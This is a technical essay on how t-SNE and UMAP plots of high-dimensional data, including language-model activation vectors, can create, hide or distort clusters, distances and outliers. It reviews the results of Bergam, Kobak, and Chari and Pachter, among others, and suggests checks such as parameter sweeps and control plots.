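Adding a single vector can remove the clusters from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one point at the mean of the 400, and the clusters disappeared. The PCA plot barely changed. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

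If n points are all at distance D from one another, each is at distance D·√(1/2 − 1/(2n)) from their mean, or about 0.71·D when n is large. In 2,000 dimensions with variance 1 in each entry, two random points are about 63 apart, give or take 1, but each is about 45 from the mean. A point added at the mean is therefore the nearest neighbor of almost every other point.

The perplexity determines how much affinity the added point receives. If the other points are all equally far away and the perplexity is 30, each point gives 39% of its affinity to the added one when the software considers 90 neighbors, and 55% when it considers all of them. Only the rest can reflect the small differences that reveal the two clusters. The added point's share grows as the perplexity falls, and reaches 100% at a perplexity of 1. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at that perplexity, one added point can make two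 very different datasets indistinguishable to t-SNE. One has no clusters and a silhouette score of 0, and the other has two clusters and a score of 0.42.

UMAP reacts less to a single such point, though several can still change the shapes of its clusters considerably. The formulas suggest this is because UMAP limits the share of affinity one neighbor can get. With 15 neighbors, a point's nearest neighbor always gets an affinity of 1 out of a total of 3.9, so the added point can take at most 26%, no matter how much closer it is than the others.

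The effect also appears with text. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics and used the language model RoBERTa to represent each as a vector of 1,024 numbers. They then added 220 points, each made by averaging the center of a cluster with ten random articles. The silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot fell by half. They designed the added points to connect articles from different topics, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what would happen with ordinary data.

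Ordinary data can contain milder versions, though, such as the hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found among text vectors. To look for them, one can count how often each vector appears among the others' nearest neighbors, remove the most frequent ones and run the plot again. Researchers may also add a central point themselves by putting a group's average vector into the data to mark its center on the plot. They should instead calculate the marker's position after the plot is finished.

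Points far from everything else have the opposite problem, because t-SNE hides them. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty strip that separates it from the other points, divided by the largest distance among those others, or by 1 if that distance is smaller. They prove that this value can't exceed about 3.27 in a t-SNE plot, and in practice it seldom went above 0.2. When they added 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles, the topic clusters stayed intact and the outliers appeared inside them.

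In a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 are fraudulent. In a sample of 5,050 that included 50 frauds, PCA kept the frauds mostly apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. A t-SNE plot is therefore an unreliable way to find rare, strange activations. UMAP hides outliers too, and tends to put them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE often leaves them at the edge.

Conversely, UMAP can also place ordinary-looking tokens far from everything else. In three of six UMAP plots of the LLaMa vectors, the ICLR Blogposts researchers saw a few distant dots that forced the rest of the plot into a smaller area. They traced some of these dots in one run and found that one text had a single outlier, a full stop, while another had 137, nearly all of them the vertical bars used to draw tables. The full stop and one of the bars had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, yet their dots almost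 overlapped. The researchers spent a day adjusting settings without eliminating the outliers, and fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made them more common. The presence or absence of isolated dots is therefore only weak evidence of whether the data contain unusual vectors.

### Distance measure and preprocessing

The ICLR Blogposts researchers used cosine distance for UMAP because they expected features to correspond to directions. Cosine distance also prevents the long first-token vectors from distorting the plot. Euclidean distance makes sense if the plot should show information carried by vector length, such as how strongly a feature is active. The choice doesn't matter for decoder directions, since they all have length one.

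Cosine distance depends on where the origin is. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. After subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the similarity is −1. Subtracting the mean doesn't change Euclidean distances. Activation vectors often share a large common component, so centering the data first can make a plot based on cosine distance look very different. The ICLR Blogposts article uses PCA without centering to keep the origin in place.

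Many pipelines also run PCA before t-SNE or UMAP. The researchers used it to reduce LLaMa's vectors from 4,096 to 512 dimensions, which saved memory and time, and left GPT-2's vectors at full size. They report that this kind of reduction has minimal impact on results, but de Bodt and colleagues warn that it can affect the plot, especially if it discards a large share of the variance.

PCA is most likely to discard rare features. A feature that adds 10 units along its direction on one token in 10,000, and nothing otherwise, contributes a variance of only about 0.01, the same as a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 across all tokens. PCA would rank the two equally, although the researcher might want to see the rare feature. A plot meant to show a rare feature should use the full vectors, or PCA fitted to a sample in which the feature is common.

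### Neighborhood size

The right perplexity or n_neighbors depends on the size of the groups being studied. A point in a group of 20 has only 19 neighbors within the group, so at a perplexity of 30, t-SNE must assign it some affinity to points outside the group. This matters for small sets such as weekday tokens, where a researcher may have only ten examples of each day.

The defaults may be too small for large datasets. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) found perplexities of about 1% of the sample size useful. For 100,000 vectors that means a perplexity of 1,000, compared with a default of 30. In their experiments, a good starting position helped preserve the coarsest structure, and a large perplexity helped at intermediate scales.

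Researchers disagree about how well changing the settings can bring out global structure. According to *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021), showing more global structure in t-SNE only requires a large enough perplexity. On a dataset with known structure, all of it began to appear when perplexity exceeded 30% of the sample size. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) argues that no obvious setting moves t-SNE or UMAP smoothly from local to global structure. These views are partly compatible, because a plot can change abruptly and still show the whole structure at the end. But raising the perplexity this far is of limited use for large collections of activations. For 100,000 vectors, 30% means a perplexity of 30,000, and with the usual rule of three neighbors per unit of perplexity, the software would have to store 9 billion affinities.

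Small neighborhoods show finer detail, but they also make it easier for chance differences to look like groups. In *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, Yang (2026) explains that using more neighbors makes UMAP's graph denser and its layouts smoother, while using fewer captures finer local structure. No single neighborhood size is correct, and a structure that appears at only one size needs an explanation.

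### Starting positions

The ICLR Blogposts researchers chose UMAP over t-SNE because it "better maintains global relationships". Much of the support for this common belief came from a 2019 comparison by Becht and colleagues in *Nature Biotechnology*. They reported that UMAP preserved the global structure of cell data better than t-SNE and gave more consistent results between runs.

Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, showed that the comparison of t-SNE and UMAP was confounded because the t-SNE software started from random positions, while the UMAP software started from Laplacian eigenmaps, which can often produce a good global layout by themselves. They reran the benchmark with both kinds of initialization for each method, on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. One score was the correlation between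 distances in the original space and distances in the plot. The other measured reproducibility by plotting random subsamples of 200,000 cells and correlating their coordinates with those in the plot of the full dataset.

| Method and start | Distances (Samusik, Wong, Han) | Reproducibility (Samusik, Wong, Han) |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
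| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

An informative initialization beat a random one in all twelve comparisons. With informative initializations, UMAP had the better distance score on two datasets and t-SNE on one, and t-SNE was at least as reproducible on all three. Kobak and Linderman concluded that there was no evidence that UMAP itself preserves global structure better than t-SNE. The belief that it does is still a weak reason to choose UMAP for activation vectors.

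They also tested a small example of 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. With random starting positions, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears. With informative starting positions, both drew a circle. The attraction acts between close neighbors, so it can smooth each stretch of the circle without untangling the whole.

Yang explains theoretically why the starting positions matter so much for UMAP. Laplacian eigenmaps minimizes the sum of v(i,j)·|yᵢ − yⱼ|², under a constraint that keeps the points from collapsing into one. Yang shows that UMAP's attraction between neighbors approximates the same sum when linked dots are already close in the plot. The optimization then mostly refines the arrangement set by the starting positions, and running it longer moves the plot further from that arrangement. The title's claim that UMAP "is" spectral clustering seems too strong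 to me, since the repulsion has a different form and the approximation fails for linked dots that are far apart. The explanation of why the starting positions matter doesn't depend on that claim.

Neither informative start, PCA or Laplacian eigenmaps, is always right. On test shapes with known curved structure, *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) shows that UMAP keeps the global arrangement when it starts from Laplacian eigenmaps but loses it when it starts from PCA. However, Laplacian eigenmaps uses only the links between neighbors, so it has no information about where unconnected groups should lie relative to one another. On the mouse cortex cells, de Bodt and colleagues found that it squeezed the major classes almost to single points. PCA uses all the vectors and can still arrange such groups, to the extent that its first two components reflect the data.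 When those components hold only 6.6% of the variance, as they do for the Wikipedia paragraphs, the arrangement deserves little trust.

Kobak and Berens argue that a random start imposes more structure on the plot than a chosen one, because the arrangement of clusters then often depends on the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. They also found that starting from PCA did not lead to a worse final value of t-SNE's objective. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, UMAP with a random start split the natural killer cells in a standard set of blood cells into two groups on opposite sides of another cluster, although the two groups shared many neighbors. The default start did not split them.

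Most t-SNE implementations now initialize the layout with PCA, according to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*. Older plots may have used a different initialization, and if a paper doesn't state which it used, readers have to guess from the software version.

### Seeds and sweeps

A common check is to run the method with several seeds and see whether the plots agree. If two clusters are adjacent in one run and far apart in the next, their relative position means nothing. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the relative position is meaningful.

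With an informative start, every run begins from essentially the same positions, so the runs tend to produce a similar overall arrangement whether or not it is correct. The runs also use the same affinities, so any distortion that arises when the method turns distances into affinities, such as the effect of a central point or the loss of differences in density, will appear in all of them.

A t-SNE map can be reproducible without preserving distances well. In Kobak and Linderman's results on the Han dataset, t-SNE initialized with PCA scored 0.92 for reproducibility across subsamples but only 0.28 for preserving distances. The reproducibility test was stricter than changing the seed, because each run also used different cells.

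The same applies to the two kinds of network component in the ICLR Blogposts article. After a reviewer asked about stability, the researchers ran UMAP repeatedly and always found the components separated. This makes it unlikely that one lucky run produced the separation, but it doesn't show how wide the gap is in the original space. The PCA plots add evidence that more UMAP seeds could not, because PCA distorts the data differently.

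Varying the settings tests more than varying the seed does. A reasonable sweep for a set of activation vectors would include:

- several neighborhood sizes, from below the size of the smallest group of interest up to about 1% of the sample;
- both PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps as starts, plus a few random starts to see which parts of the arrangement are arbitrary;
- a fresh random sample of vectors, with the sample size held fixed, since UMAP's balance of forces changes with the number of points;
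- one run without the most frequent nearest neighbors.

de Bodt and colleagues recommend varying settings that have a clear meaning, such as the neighborhood size or the strength of attraction, and leaving the technical settings of the optimizer at their defaults. They also advise stating the software version, the settings and the range tried, and putting alternative plots in a supplement. This matters because a sweep also gives a researcher many plots to choose from. Someone who tries twenty settings and prints the one with the expected groups has let the expectation pick the evidence.

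The ICLR Blogposts article names its model as GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but describes a model with 12 blocks, like the smallest GPT-2. A reader who wanted to reproduce the plots would first have to find out which model was used.

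## Reading clusters: when separate groups on the page are not separate in the data

Researchers most often use t-SNE and UMAP plots to argue that a set of vectors falls into groups. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, t-SNE separates groups that exist in the data. But these proofs don't show that groups separated in a plot are also separate in the data, which is what a reader of the plot needs to know.

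### What the recovery guarantees cover

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analyzed the early exaggeration phase, in which t-SNE temporarily strengthens all attraction. They proved that the dots of a cluster contract into a small ball if three conditions hold:

- Every pair of points in the cluster has an affinity p(i,j) of at least 1/(10·n·m), where n is the number of points in the dataset and m the number in the cluster.
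- The exaggeration factor multiplied by the step size is in a suitable range, for which about n/10 works.
- All dots start inside a tiny square.

The less affinity the cluster's points have for points outside it, the smaller the ball becomes.

Two balls could still land on the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start, but their theorem doesn't exclude it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out for clusters that are roughly round, clearly apart and not very small in the original data, by tracking the center of each cluster. To count as round, a cluster needs a typical squared distance b such that no two members have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), for some number γ, and every member has at least 51% of the cluster within squared distance b. To count as separate, points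 from different clusters need a squared distance of at least 1 + γ·log n times the larger of the two b's. With n = 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, that factor is 1.92.

Under these conditions, t-SNE has at least a 99% probability of producing a plot in which any two points in the same cluster are at most half as far from each other as from any point outside that cluster. However, the theorem covers a version of t-SNE that few people run. It requires an exaggeration factor far above k²·√n·log n for k clusters and n points. For two clusters and 10,000 points, that means far above 3,700, while the usual default is 12. It also sets the Gaussian widths from nearest-neighbor distances instead of a perplexity.

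Linderman and Steinerberger write that if t-SNE with strong exaggeration shows k clusters, the data contain exactly k clusters. But they assume "clustered data", and people usually make the plot to find out whether the data are clustered.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

t-SNE's affinity is a fraction built from terms of the form exp(−D²/2σᵢ²). Suppose every squared distance grows by the same constant C. Then

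exp(−(D² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−D²/2σᵢ²) · exp(−C/2σᵢ²)

Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in t-SNE's affinity formula by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. The affinities at any given width σᵢ are unchanged, and so is their perplexity, which means the search for σᵢ finds the same width as before. The layout stage then receives the same input and, from the same starting positions, produces the same plot.

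For any positive constant C, there is a dataset whose squared distances are all larger by exactly C. It can be built by giving each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, and each adds C/2 to their squared distance.

For example, take two groups in which the squared distance is 1 between members of the same group and 4 between members of different groups. The distances are 1 and 2, so every point has a silhouette score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 96 to every squared distance gives 97 and 100. The distances are now 9.85 and 10, and the silhouette score is about 0.015. At a width of 1, t-SNE gives a member of the same group about 4.5 times the affinity of a member of the other group in both datasets, because this ratio depends only on the difference between the squared distances, which is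 still 3. The two datasets therefore have the same plot. Adding 9,996 instead would reduce the score to 0.00015 without changing the plot.

### Noise and other private content

Adding random noise to the coordinates has almost the same effect as adding a constant to every squared distance. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.108 in each of 4,096 coordinates adds 2 × 0.108² × 4,096, or about 96, to the squared distance between two points on average. The added amount varies from pair to pair with a spread of about 2, which is close to the difference of 3 between within-group and between-group pairs in the example. For a given point, a random member of the other group would now be closer than a random member of its own group roughly one time in eight. With 1,000 points per group, however, more than nine in ten of a point's 90 nearest neighbors would still come from its own group,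 so t-SNE should still draw two islands.

Some researchers regard this invariance as a strength. *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants* (Lee and Verleysen, 2011) uses it to explain why t-SNE and its relatives outperform methods that try to preserve distances. In high dimensions, distances concentrate near a large common value, which t-SNE in effect subtracts. Bergam and colleagues accept that this can help. When they sampled two normally distributed clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more nearly equal as the dimension rose, but the t-SNE plot changed little.

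The subtraction can help or mislead, depending on where the constant comes from. In a biological measurement, much of it may be instrument error, which is useful to remove. An activation vector has no measurement error, so the constant comes from whatever else the network represents about each token, such as its position, its grammar and the subject of the passage. If one feature separates two sets of tokens and individual tokens also differ in a hundred others, a t-SNE plot can show two tight clusters, even though the separating feature accounts for a tiny part of the difference between any two tokens.

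Lee and Verleysen also describe a case where the subtraction fails. Near-duplicates, such as two scans of the same document, stay close together while every other distance is large. Each one then takes a large share of the other's affinity, just as an added central point does. Lee and Verleysen propose raising all distances below a threshold to that threshold. For activation vectors, it is simpler to remove repeated passages from the text beforehand.

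### Impostor datasets

Bergam and colleagues used the invariance to prove a theorem about silhouette scores. For any dataset divided into groups of at least two points, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original's. t-SNE has exactly the same possible final plots for both datasets at every perplexity. It follows that, for two groups of equal size, a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can be the best possible t-SNE plot for datasets with any score between 0 and 1. They proved equivalent results for two other standard measures of cluster separation.

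They also built such an impostor from real data, a standard set of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers per cell. They scaled down all the squared distances until the largest equaled a small ε, then added 1 to each, so every squared distance is between 1 and 1 + ε. The t-SNE plots of the cells and the impostor are hard to tell apart, even though points in different groups of the impostor are barely farther apart than points in the same group.

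The recipe preserves the order of the distances, so each cell in the impostor has the same nearest neighbor as before, the same second-nearest, and so on. The theorem is therefore compatible with the claim that a plot reveals which points belong together. But wide white gaps in the plot don't establish that the groups are "sharply distinct" in the model's activations, because the same gaps would appear if the groups were almost on top of each other.

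A companion theorem concerns data in which all points are nearly the same distance apart. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce for n points, however different, there are two datasets that lead to those plots and whose squared distances agree to within any chosen tolerance, such as one part in a million. The proof uses the same shrinking and shifting, which can bring any dataset as close as desired to one with all distances equal. To demonstrate the result, Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and obtained very different plots by changing the distances by 1% or less.

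For comparison, the squared distances between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions vary by about 2.2% from pair to pair, which is more than enough variation to produce any plot. But random variation rarely forms a coherent pattern, and Bergam and colleagues deliberately moved all pairs within a group slightly closer together. Their demonstration shows that a striking plot can result from a small difference in distances, but it is weaker evidence that pure noise will produce striking plots.

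### How far UMAP and PCA change this

UMAP has a similar invariance. It subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbor, so adding a constant to all the distances doesn't change the affinities. Adding a constant to the squared distances changes the affinities somewhat, but it doesn't change each point's nearest neighbors, which mostly determine UMAP's layout.

Bergam and colleagues' experiments fit this reasoning. When they ran UMAP on the blood cells and then on the impostor, it produced qualitatively the same clusters in different positions. It was also extremely unstable on the nearly equidistant points. Switching from t-SNE to UMAP therefore doesn't let a reader tell from the plot how strongly the clusters are separated in the data.

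Running PCA first breaks the exact invariance, because PCA discards part of the private content. In the example with 4,096 noisy coordinates, noise adds 96 to each squared distance, and keeping 50 components would leave only a few units of that. But Bergam and colleagues found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores even after PCA, in a test with 1,000 points from two normal distributions in 100 dimensions. A silhouette score computed after PCA can also be much higher than one computed on the full vectors.

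### Clusters in data that have none

An impostor has at least a faint grouping. Other experiments started from data without any.

In *Current Projection Methods-Induced Biases at Subgroup Detection for Machine-Learning Based Data-Analysis*, Lötsch and Ultsch (2019) placed 4,002 points evenly on the surface of a sphere, each with six nearest neighbors at equal distances. They ran t-SNE eight times with default settings and different seeds. Some plots contained clearly separate regions that a reader would take for subgroups, and the apparent number of subgroups changed with the seed.

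They then tried to fix the problem by tuning the settings. A second dataset consisted of two interlocked rings, which t-SNE had drawn as three clusters. Settings that corrected the rings still split the sphere into at least three groups. A perplexity of 2,000, half the size of the dataset, corrected the sphere but distorted the rings. They concluded that effective tuning requires knowing the data's true structure in advance.

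No method can flatten a sphere without cutting or folding it somewhere. When a method cuts the sphere, the random start influences where, and the cut looks the same on the page as a gap between two groups. The invariance to added constants does not cause this failure.

False clusters can also come from placing new points into an existing plot, which UMAP's software allows. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, fitted UMAP to a set of cells and used that fit to place points spread uniformly at random through the high-dimensional space. The random points took on a structure like that of the cells, because the software places each new point according to its nearest neighbors among the original points, and every point has nearest neighbors, even if they are all far away.

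The ICLR Blogposts researchers used the same feature for their activation vectors. This does little harm when the fitted and added vectors come from the same model, layer and kind of text. It is much riskier to place vectors from one model or layer into a plot fitted to another and then cite the matching islands as evidence that the two share features. The islands would tend to match even if the new vectors were random.

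### The dispute over 100 points

In the blog post *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, the biostatistician Rafael Irizarry (2024) drew 100 points from a single normal distribution of three variables with pairwise correlations of 0.8. UMAP separated them into groups, and drawing the points again gave a different picture each time.

Nikolay Oskolkov, a bioinformatician at Lund University, questioned whether the plot showed 3-dimensional or 100-dimensional data, because Irizarry had given the software a 100-by-100 table of distances. Unless the user specifies that the table contains distances, the software treats each row as a point with 100 coordinates. Irizarry updated the post in February 2025 after making sure that UMAP treated its input as distances, and kept the conclusion that UMAP artificially separates the data.

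In *Is UMAP accurate?*, Oskolkov (2025) reran the example on the table of distances and then on the raw data with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points, and questioned whether 100 points are enough for statistics. Oskolkov concluded that the clusters in such plots are "(mostly) not fake", that the distances between them are mostly fake, and that users should validate what they see.

Irizarry's cloud is about 3.6 times as long as it is wide, and 100 points cover such a shape unevenly, leaving thin patches that UMAP can widen into gaps. More points fill in the thin patches, so the objection about sample size is fair. But interpretability plots often contain no more than 100 points, for example when each dot is a weekday, a country or a feature from one small group. Irizarry's example is more relevant to those plots than a plot of 10,000 points.

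Irizarry's other example used real genotypes. UMAP placed Puerto Rican and African American individuals in two distinct clusters, with some members of each population in the other's cluster. On a PCA plot, the same people lay between the European and West African samples without a clear break, as their mixed ancestry would suggest. Oskolkov agreed that PCA is the better tool here, arguing that geneticists want to know how closely populations are related and that distances between UMAP clusters can't show this. That reply seems incomplete, because the UMAP plot also split a continuum into two groups.

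De Bodt and colleagues found a related effect in their plots of human genotypes from around the world. Someone with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster rather than between two. The same could happen to a token whose activation vector mixes two features, so empty space between clusters is poor evidence that the model has no intermediate cases.

### Clusters that the plot misses

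t-SNE can also hide real clusters. As the example of the added central point showed, a single vector can be enough to erase two of them from the plot. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found that real clusters can also disappear when no such point is added.

The researchers used five datasets, ranging from 58,000 records with 9 numbers each to 11 million simulated particle collisions with 28 each. One contained 120,024 radar measurements of forests with 8,192 numbers each, comparable in size to the activation vectors of a large language model. To check for clusters, the researchers sorted the rows and columns of the affinity table by cluster. High affinities formed dense blocks along the diagonal, so most strong links were within clusters. t-SNE computes its layout from this table, so the clusters were still present after the first stage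 and could only be lost in the layout.

The clusters did disappear in the t-SNE plots. On three datasets, t-SNE drew one large diamond of many small fragments, and on the other two it drew a ball and a tangle, even though Yang and colleagues had run ten times the default number of steps. On the three smaller datasets, they also varied the perplexity from 10 to 150 and changed the heaviness of the curve's tail, but neither helped. Two alternative optimizers mostly reached lower values of t-SNE's objective, but their plots were no clearer. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters well, though its layouts scored worse on t-SNE's objective. The problem is therefore the objective, since optimizing it better moves the plot away from the layout that shows the clusters. Yang and colleagues didn't try keeping the exaggeration on for the whole run, which makes clusters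 more compact and might have helped.

These failures don't contradict the recovery theorems, because the data don't meet the theorems' conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger require a minimum affinity between every two members of a cluster. Yang and colleagues found that 23% of within-cluster pairs in one popular image benchmark and 48% in another fell below this minimum. They also checked the conditions of Arora and colleagues on seven datasets, and none met them for any γ they tried.

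The minimum affinity is a restrictive condition. With a perplexity of 30, modern software gives each point a nonzero affinity for only 90 neighbors. A cluster of m points contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, but at most 90m of them can have a nonzero affinity, so some pairs in any cluster of more than 181 points have an affinity of zero. Almost every cluster in a large set of activation vectors is bigger than that.

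The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. t-SNE separates the handwritten digits of MNIST well even though they also violate the minimum affinity condition. But no theorem guarantees that t-SNE will show large, irregular clusters, so a plot of activation vectors with no visible clusters is weak evidence that the model doesn't distinguish between the inputs.

### Do the groups exist in the original space?

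A plot can suggest a grouping, but the evidence for it has to come from the original vectors. De Bodt and colleagues recommend clustering in higher dimensions and using two-dimensional plots only to explore and communicate. They also say the field still needs dedicated tools for confirming visible clusters, so no standard test exists.

Repeating the plot with other settings helps only partly. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used UMAP on 260,000 token sequences, each described by 16 numbers. The researchers varied n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed every pattern that didn't appear in all the plots. This unusually thorough sweep should catch gaps that depend on the neighborhood size, but it can't show how strongly the surviving groups differ. In t-SNE, the invariance to added constants holds at every perplexity, so an impostor dataset would pass the same test.

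Some other methods are also not independent checks on the clusters in a plot. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that t-SNE's early phase behaves like spectral clustering, which groups points by their links to neighbors, and they warn against using the two to verify each other. Some researchers use UMAP to reduce the data to 5 or 10 dimensions and cluster there, which has a similar weakness because it uses the same affinities as the two-dimensional plot.

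*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) notes that a low silhouette score in the original space doesn't rule out separate groups either. Suppose two normal clouds in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centers 24 apart. Points in the same cloud are typically about 90.5 apart and points in different clouds about 93.6 apart, so the silhouette score is only about 0.03. Yet the clouds have almost no overlap along the line joining their centers, because the centers are 24 standard deviations apart.

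A more direct test is to average the vectors of each apparent group, project every vector onto the line between the two averages, and check whether the values form two humps with a gap. The test must use fresh data, because in high dimensions the vectors that produced the averages form two humps even when there are no real groups. For example, if 200 random vectors with 4,096 entries are split into two arbitrary halves, the averages of the halves differ by chance, and projecting the same vectors onto the line between them gives two humps about nine standard deviations apart. New random vectors would form a single hump in the middle. Half of the activation vectors should therefore be used to define the groups and the line, and the other half to make the histogram.

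A single hump doesn't rule out every kind of grouping. For example, no straight line separates the two interlocked rings that Lötsch and Ultsch used. For such shapes, the researcher can split the original vectors in half, cluster each half without using the plot, and check whether both halves give the same groups.

Researchers can also easily make a control plot by drawing as many random vectors as there are activation vectors from a single normal distribution with the activations' mean and covariance, then plotting them with the same settings. If the control also splits into separate groups, as Irizarry's 100 points did, researchers need other evidence before interpreting the groups in the real plot.

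## Reading distances, sizes and densities: the dispute in single-cell genomics

Readers tend to compare the islands in a plot, taking adjacent islands to be related, a wide one to be varied, and a dense one to be uniform. Neither the t-SNE nor the UMAP objective makes these comparisons reliable, even when the islands match real groups. Biologists have argued over how much this matters in practice, and both sides have presented measurements.

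### Why biologists rely on these plots

Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, so each cell is represented by a vector with one entry per gene. A common workflow keeps the 2,000 or so genes that vary most, takes logarithms, reduces the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA and then runs t-SNE or UMAP.

A table of 50,000 cells by 2,000 genes is too large to read, but a single colored plot gives an overview of the dozens of cell types a tissue may contain. Chari and Pachter group biologists' uses of these plots into four kinds: judging whether software has merged two datasets properly, checking clusters and how they relate, comparing how densely cells from two conditions fill a region, and following cells as they develop. Each use depends on the two-dimensional plot preserving some property of the original space.

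### Neighbors, cell types and single distances

To test how well plots preserve neighborhoods, Chari and Pachter used mouse datasets of 904 to 56,528 cells. For each cell, they listed the 30 nearest neighbors among the gene vectors and the 30 nearest in the plot. They computed the Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is one minus the fraction of all listed cells that appear on both. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance for t-SNE and UMAP was consistently above 0.7 and generally rose with the size of the dataset. Skipping PCA often increased it. However, the 50-dimensional PCA vectors had already lost many of the original neighbors, especially in the larger datasets, so the step from PCA to the plot caused only part of the loss.

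They ranked cell types by their average distance from a given type, once in the original space and once in the plot, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Tau was 0.4 or less for the plots, at least a third lower than for the PCA vectors, and sometimes the order was reversed. A tau of 0.4 means that the plot correctly answers 70% of questions like "is type B or type C closer to type A?", compared with 50% by guessing. So the arrangement of islands holds some information about which types are similar, but not enough to rely on for any particular pair.

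To test single distances, Chari and Pachter used groups of cells that are all about equally far from one another. They found more than 2.5 million such groups, with three to eight cells each, in cells from mouse embryos. In some groups the cells were all close together and in others they were all far apart, but UMAP scattered both kinds across the page in the same way. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group was close to 1 in the original space and 4 to 200 times as large in the two-dimensional plots.

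These distortions can change the conclusion of a study. Chari and Pachter used two competing algorithms to merge two sets of human pancreas cells that had been measured with different laboratory techniques. The algorithms mixed the sets to a similar degree in the merged vectors. In the UMAP plots, however, one algorithm seemed to mix them well and the other seemed to keep them apart, so a reader would have concluded that one was better. Interpretability researchers face the same risk when they plot activations from two layers or two languages together and look for overlap.

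Density comparisons also depended on the parameter settings. Chari and Pachter compared embryos grown inside and outside the womb, varying n_neighbors and perplexity from 5 to about 100. At some settings, a population of cells seemed to exist in only one condition, and at others in both.

### The elephant

The best-known part of the paper is Picasso, a method that arranges the cells in any shape the user chooses. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each cell's vector to two numbers and reconstruct the vector from them. The two numbers are the cell's position in the plot. Training also moves each cell's position toward its own point on a target shape.

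Chari and Pachter used the shape of an elephant as the target for plots of three datasets, which had 3,850 to 6,963 cells each. They scored the plots in two ways. The first score was the correlation between distances in the original space and distances in the plot, measured between the centers of cell types. The second was the same correlation for the average distance within each type, which measures whether the plot shows more varied types as more spread out. The elephant plots did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on distances between types, and better than both on spread within types.

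This is strong evidence against reading distances and sizes from a t-SNE or UMAP plot, since a drawing with an arbitrary outline does at least as well. It is weaker evidence that the whole plot is arbitrary. Picasso also learns from the data through the rebuilding step, so a plot that only matches its score can still reflect the data. The two scores also don't measure whether cells of different types overlap in the plot.

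### What the plane cannot hold

Some distortion is unavoidable whatever the method. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 points that are all the same distance from one another, so a flat page can hold only three, at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

How badly must a larger set of equidistant points be distorted? Let d be the smallest distance between any two dots on the page and D the largest. Draw a disc of diameter d around each of the n dots. The discs don't overlap, so they cover an area of n·πd²/4. They all fit in a region no more than D + d across, and no region of that width has a larger area than a circle, π(D + d)²/4. Therefore

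D/d ≥ √n − 1

When 10,000 equidistant points are drawn in two dimensions, the largest distance between points is at least 99 times the smallest. Chari and Pachter prove a similar but weaker bound, √((n − 2)/2), which gives 71. Arranging the points in a hexagonal grid within a circle gives a ratio of about 105, so the lowest possible ratio is between 99 and about 105.

The bound does not explain all of the distortion that Chari and Pachter measured. Eight points can be drawn with a ratio of about 2.2 between the largest and smallest distances, by placing one in the middle and seven in a ring around it, but their small groups of cells often had much higher ratios. The rest of the distortion comes from the methods, which aren't designed to preserve these distances, and from the thousands of other cells that have to fit in the same plot.

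Chari and Pachter also cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, and write that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% "would require at least 1,842 dimensions". But the lemma gives a sufficient number of dimensions, not a necessary one. It guarantees that any n points can be mapped into k dimensions, with every squared distance changed by at most a fraction ε, if k is at least a constant times ln n / ε². With a constant of 8, 10,000 points need no more than 8 × 9.21 / 0.04 = 1,842 dimensions. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, state the lemma with a constant of 12, which would give 2,763.

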